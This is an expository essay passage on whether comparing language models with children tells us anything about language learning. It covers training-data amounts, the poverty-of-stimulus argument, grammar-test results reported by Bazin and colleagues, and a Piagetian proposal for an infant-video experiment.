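Matching a network and a child on one factor, such as the amount of language, may not make the comparison fairer if other factors still differ. A network that reads 50 million words has received as much language as a child of about five, but the child also had an evolved brain and five years of sight, touch and company. Repetition also matters. Bazin and colleagues point out that some BabyLM entries went through their 100 million words ten times, so they trained on a billion words in total.

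Researchers can randomize a network's initial weights or remove relative clauses from its training data, but they cannot run equivalent experiments on children. Natural differences between children help, but a child who hears more words usually differs from other children in other ways too, which makes the effect of hearing more words hard to isolate.

### The case for the comparison

A network can be informative about children even if it learns very differently from them. Some linguists argue that children hear too little language to learn grammar without inborn knowledge that is specific to language. If a network without such knowledge learned the same grammar from similar input, this argument would fail, because the input would be enough for at least one general learner. A network's failure would prove much less, since another network might succeed.

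So far, the networks have not succeeded. Bazin and colleagues found that, on a widely used grammar test, the best model trained on 10 million words scored 81% and the best trained on 100 million scored 86%, while individual adults scored nearly 90%. GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions, one of the constructions most often discussed in this debate. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have neither refuted nor confirmed the argument for inborn knowledge.

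They also find that training on speech addressed to children instead of ordinary written text has no consistent effect on scores, and take this as a sign that networks and children learn differently. This conclusion would follow only if such speech were important for children, which is disputed, since in some societies adults rarely talk to small children.

Luo and colleagues argue more boldly that children and language models share a learning mechanism. Piaget thought that children learn by fitting new experience into their existing mental structures and by rebuilding those structures when it doesn't fit. Neither process is specific to language, objects or people. On this view, infants may first learn general-purpose representations of the world from what they perceive, and what looks like inborn knowledge of objects may be the earliest product of this learning. Language models also acquire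 general-purpose representations before anyone trains them for a particular use.

The similarity is very general, and Luo and colleagues admit that Piaget's theory does not explain how a child's representations become more powerful. But the similarity suggests an experiment. Researchers could train a network without specialised parts on video from cameras worn by infants, then test it with the looking-time experiments that psychologists use, treating the network's prediction error as the counterpart of an infant's surprise. If the network came to expect hidden objects to reappear after about as much experience as an infant needs, general learning would be a serious candidate to explain that ability in infants. If it needed a thousand times as much, something in the infant's starting state, body or way of learning would have to account for the difference.
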